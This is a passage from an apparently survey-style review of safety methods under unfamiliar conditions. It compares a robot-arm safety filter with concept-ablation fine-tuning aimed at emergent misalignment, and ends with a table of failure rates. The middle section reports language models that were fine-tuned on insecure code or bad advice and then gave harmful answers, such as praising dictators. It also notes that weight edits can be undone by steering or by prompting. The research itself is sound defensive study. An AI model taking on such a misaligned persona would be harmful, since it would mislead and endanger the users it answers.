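The clearest comparison on a real arm was a task in which it sorted red blocks while a person picked up green ones. Over 30 trials each, the arm completed the task 80% of the time with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter. Without a filter, it completed the task 77% of the time. The recorded paths support Römer and colleagues' explanation, because the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the training recordings, and the policy then struggled to recover.

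They also tested PACS on taking blocks from a person's hand and on putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Across all tasks, the arm succeeded 80% of the time with PACS and 79% without it. The arm never broke the safety rule with PACS, but broke it in every trial without PACS. These violations weren't necessarily collisions, because the arm breaks the rule whenever it moves too fast to rule out harmful contact.

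Path-consistent filtering avoids unfamiliar situations by never leaving the path, but it risks stalling because it can't go around obstacles. If someone leaves a box in the way, the arm will wait, a case Römer and colleagues leave to future work. The method suits policies trained without a filter and tasks in which stopping is safe. For a policy that has practised detours, as SAFTER's has, going around the box would be better.

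### Projecting out concepts during fine-tuning

Language models often face new conditions, because developers fine-tune them on narrow data and users then ask about anything. Betley and colleagues found an extreme case, called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws, the models sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators.

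Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) tries to prevent this with a projection. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026) describe it in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, researchers look for directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts. During training, a linear projection removes the activations' components along these directions, so the model has to learn the task in some other way. The researchers switch the projection off before testing the finished model. This differs from the null-space methods, which restrict weight updates, and from activation capping, which has to stay on while the model runs. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method cut misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

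*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested the same idea on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. To find the directions, Nadaf had the original model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing them as carefully cautious. The differences between the two sets of activations gave a small subspace.

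Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers to broader questions misaligned. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations throughout training, the figure fell to 0.0%. With a random subspace of the same size, it was 27.5%. The random subspace probably carried less of the model's normal activity, though, so this comparison doesn't rule out that removing any equally active subspace would also lower the figure.

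The projection also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. Its score for learning this narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero. A developer needs to know whether useful training would survive the projection, but this measure can't show that. It relies on the same alignment score as the main result, so any change that improves all the answers will look like a failure to learn bad ones. Drake and Eberstadt obtained a more encouraging result with insecure code. According to Nadaf, their version of the projection reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6% while the model kept its coding skill.

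Where and when the projection is applied seems to matter a lot. When Nadaf applied the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. The two experiments trained different sets of weights, so they aren't exactly comparable. Projecting the subspace out of the activations of a model that had already learned the bad behaviour removed only about a third of the misalignment.

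Editing the weights after training worked even less well. Nadaf removed the subspace from some of the weight matrices, but adding the same small amount of it to the activations still brought back the misaligned tendency. A prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected also increased the edited model's preference for misaligned answers. A developer who tests such a model only on ordinary questions could miss this. The prompt test used a single setting and measured probabilities instead of written answers, so it doesn't show how often users would see the problem.

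Drake and Eberstadt also found a case in which steering away from the unwanted direction increased misalignment. They fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen models on bad medical advice and steered away from the misaligned direction during training. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Steering along random directions caused no such rise. Projection removes everything along the unwanted direction, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount, which can push the activations past zero. Training may then compensate by strengthening the unwanted direction.

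### Comparing the measured rates

The table shows the main results. "Without" means no projection, and for Cinun and Hu it means a separate policy that was also trained without one. "Unfinished" is the share of trials with the projection that ended in neither success nor failure. For Römer and colleagues, it includes all unsuccessful trials.

| Study | Conditions | What counts as a failure | Without (%) | With (%) | Unfinished (%) |
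|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinun and Hu | SAFTER, low shift | Collision, fall or wall contact | 65.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Cinun and Hu | SAFTER, medium shift | Same | 79.2 | 11.4 | 0 |
| Cinun and Hu | SAFTER, high shift | Same | 82.6 | 38.6 | 0 |
| Seo and colleagues | Plain latent-space shield, diffusion policy, usual blocks | Dropped block | 44 | 51 | 7 |
| Seo and colleagues | UNISafe, diffusion policy, usual blocks | Same | 44 | 15 | 28 |
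| Seo and colleagues | Plain latent-space shield, diffusion policy, changed blocks | Same | 58 | 62 | 20 |
| Seo and colleagues | UNISafe, diffusion policy, changed blocks | Same | 58 | 31 | 31 |
| Römer and colleagues | PACS, real arm near a moving person or printed face | Any violation of the safety rule | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Nadaf | Projection during training on bad advice, unrelated questions | Coherent but misaligned answer | 27.7 | 0.0 | – |
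| Drake and Eberstadt | Projection applied to a model already trained on bad advice, unrelated questions | Coherent but misaligned answer | 21 | 10 | – |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because a dropped block, a fall and a bad answer differ in seriousness and the researchers chose how difficult to make each test. A reported rate of zero is also uncertain when there were few trials. Römer and colleagues found no violations in 120 trials with PACS, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

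The language-model rows need particular care. A single percentage could stay the same while the answers became more dangerous, or change because the model had become less capable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall misalignment rates can misbehave in very different ways. They also warn that such tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

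To predict a failure rate in use, a developer would also have to know how often unfamiliar conditions occur. If a fraction $w_i$ of trips takes place in condition $i$, where the failure rate is $r_i$, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

SAFTER's robot failed in 0.3% of runs on its training maps and 38.6% of runs in the high-shift environment. If 90% of its trips resembled the training maps and 10% resembled the high-shift environment, it would fail on 4.1% of trips, and more than 90% of those failures would happen on the high-shift trips. If only 1% of trips resembled the high-shift environment, it would fail on 0.7% of trips overall.
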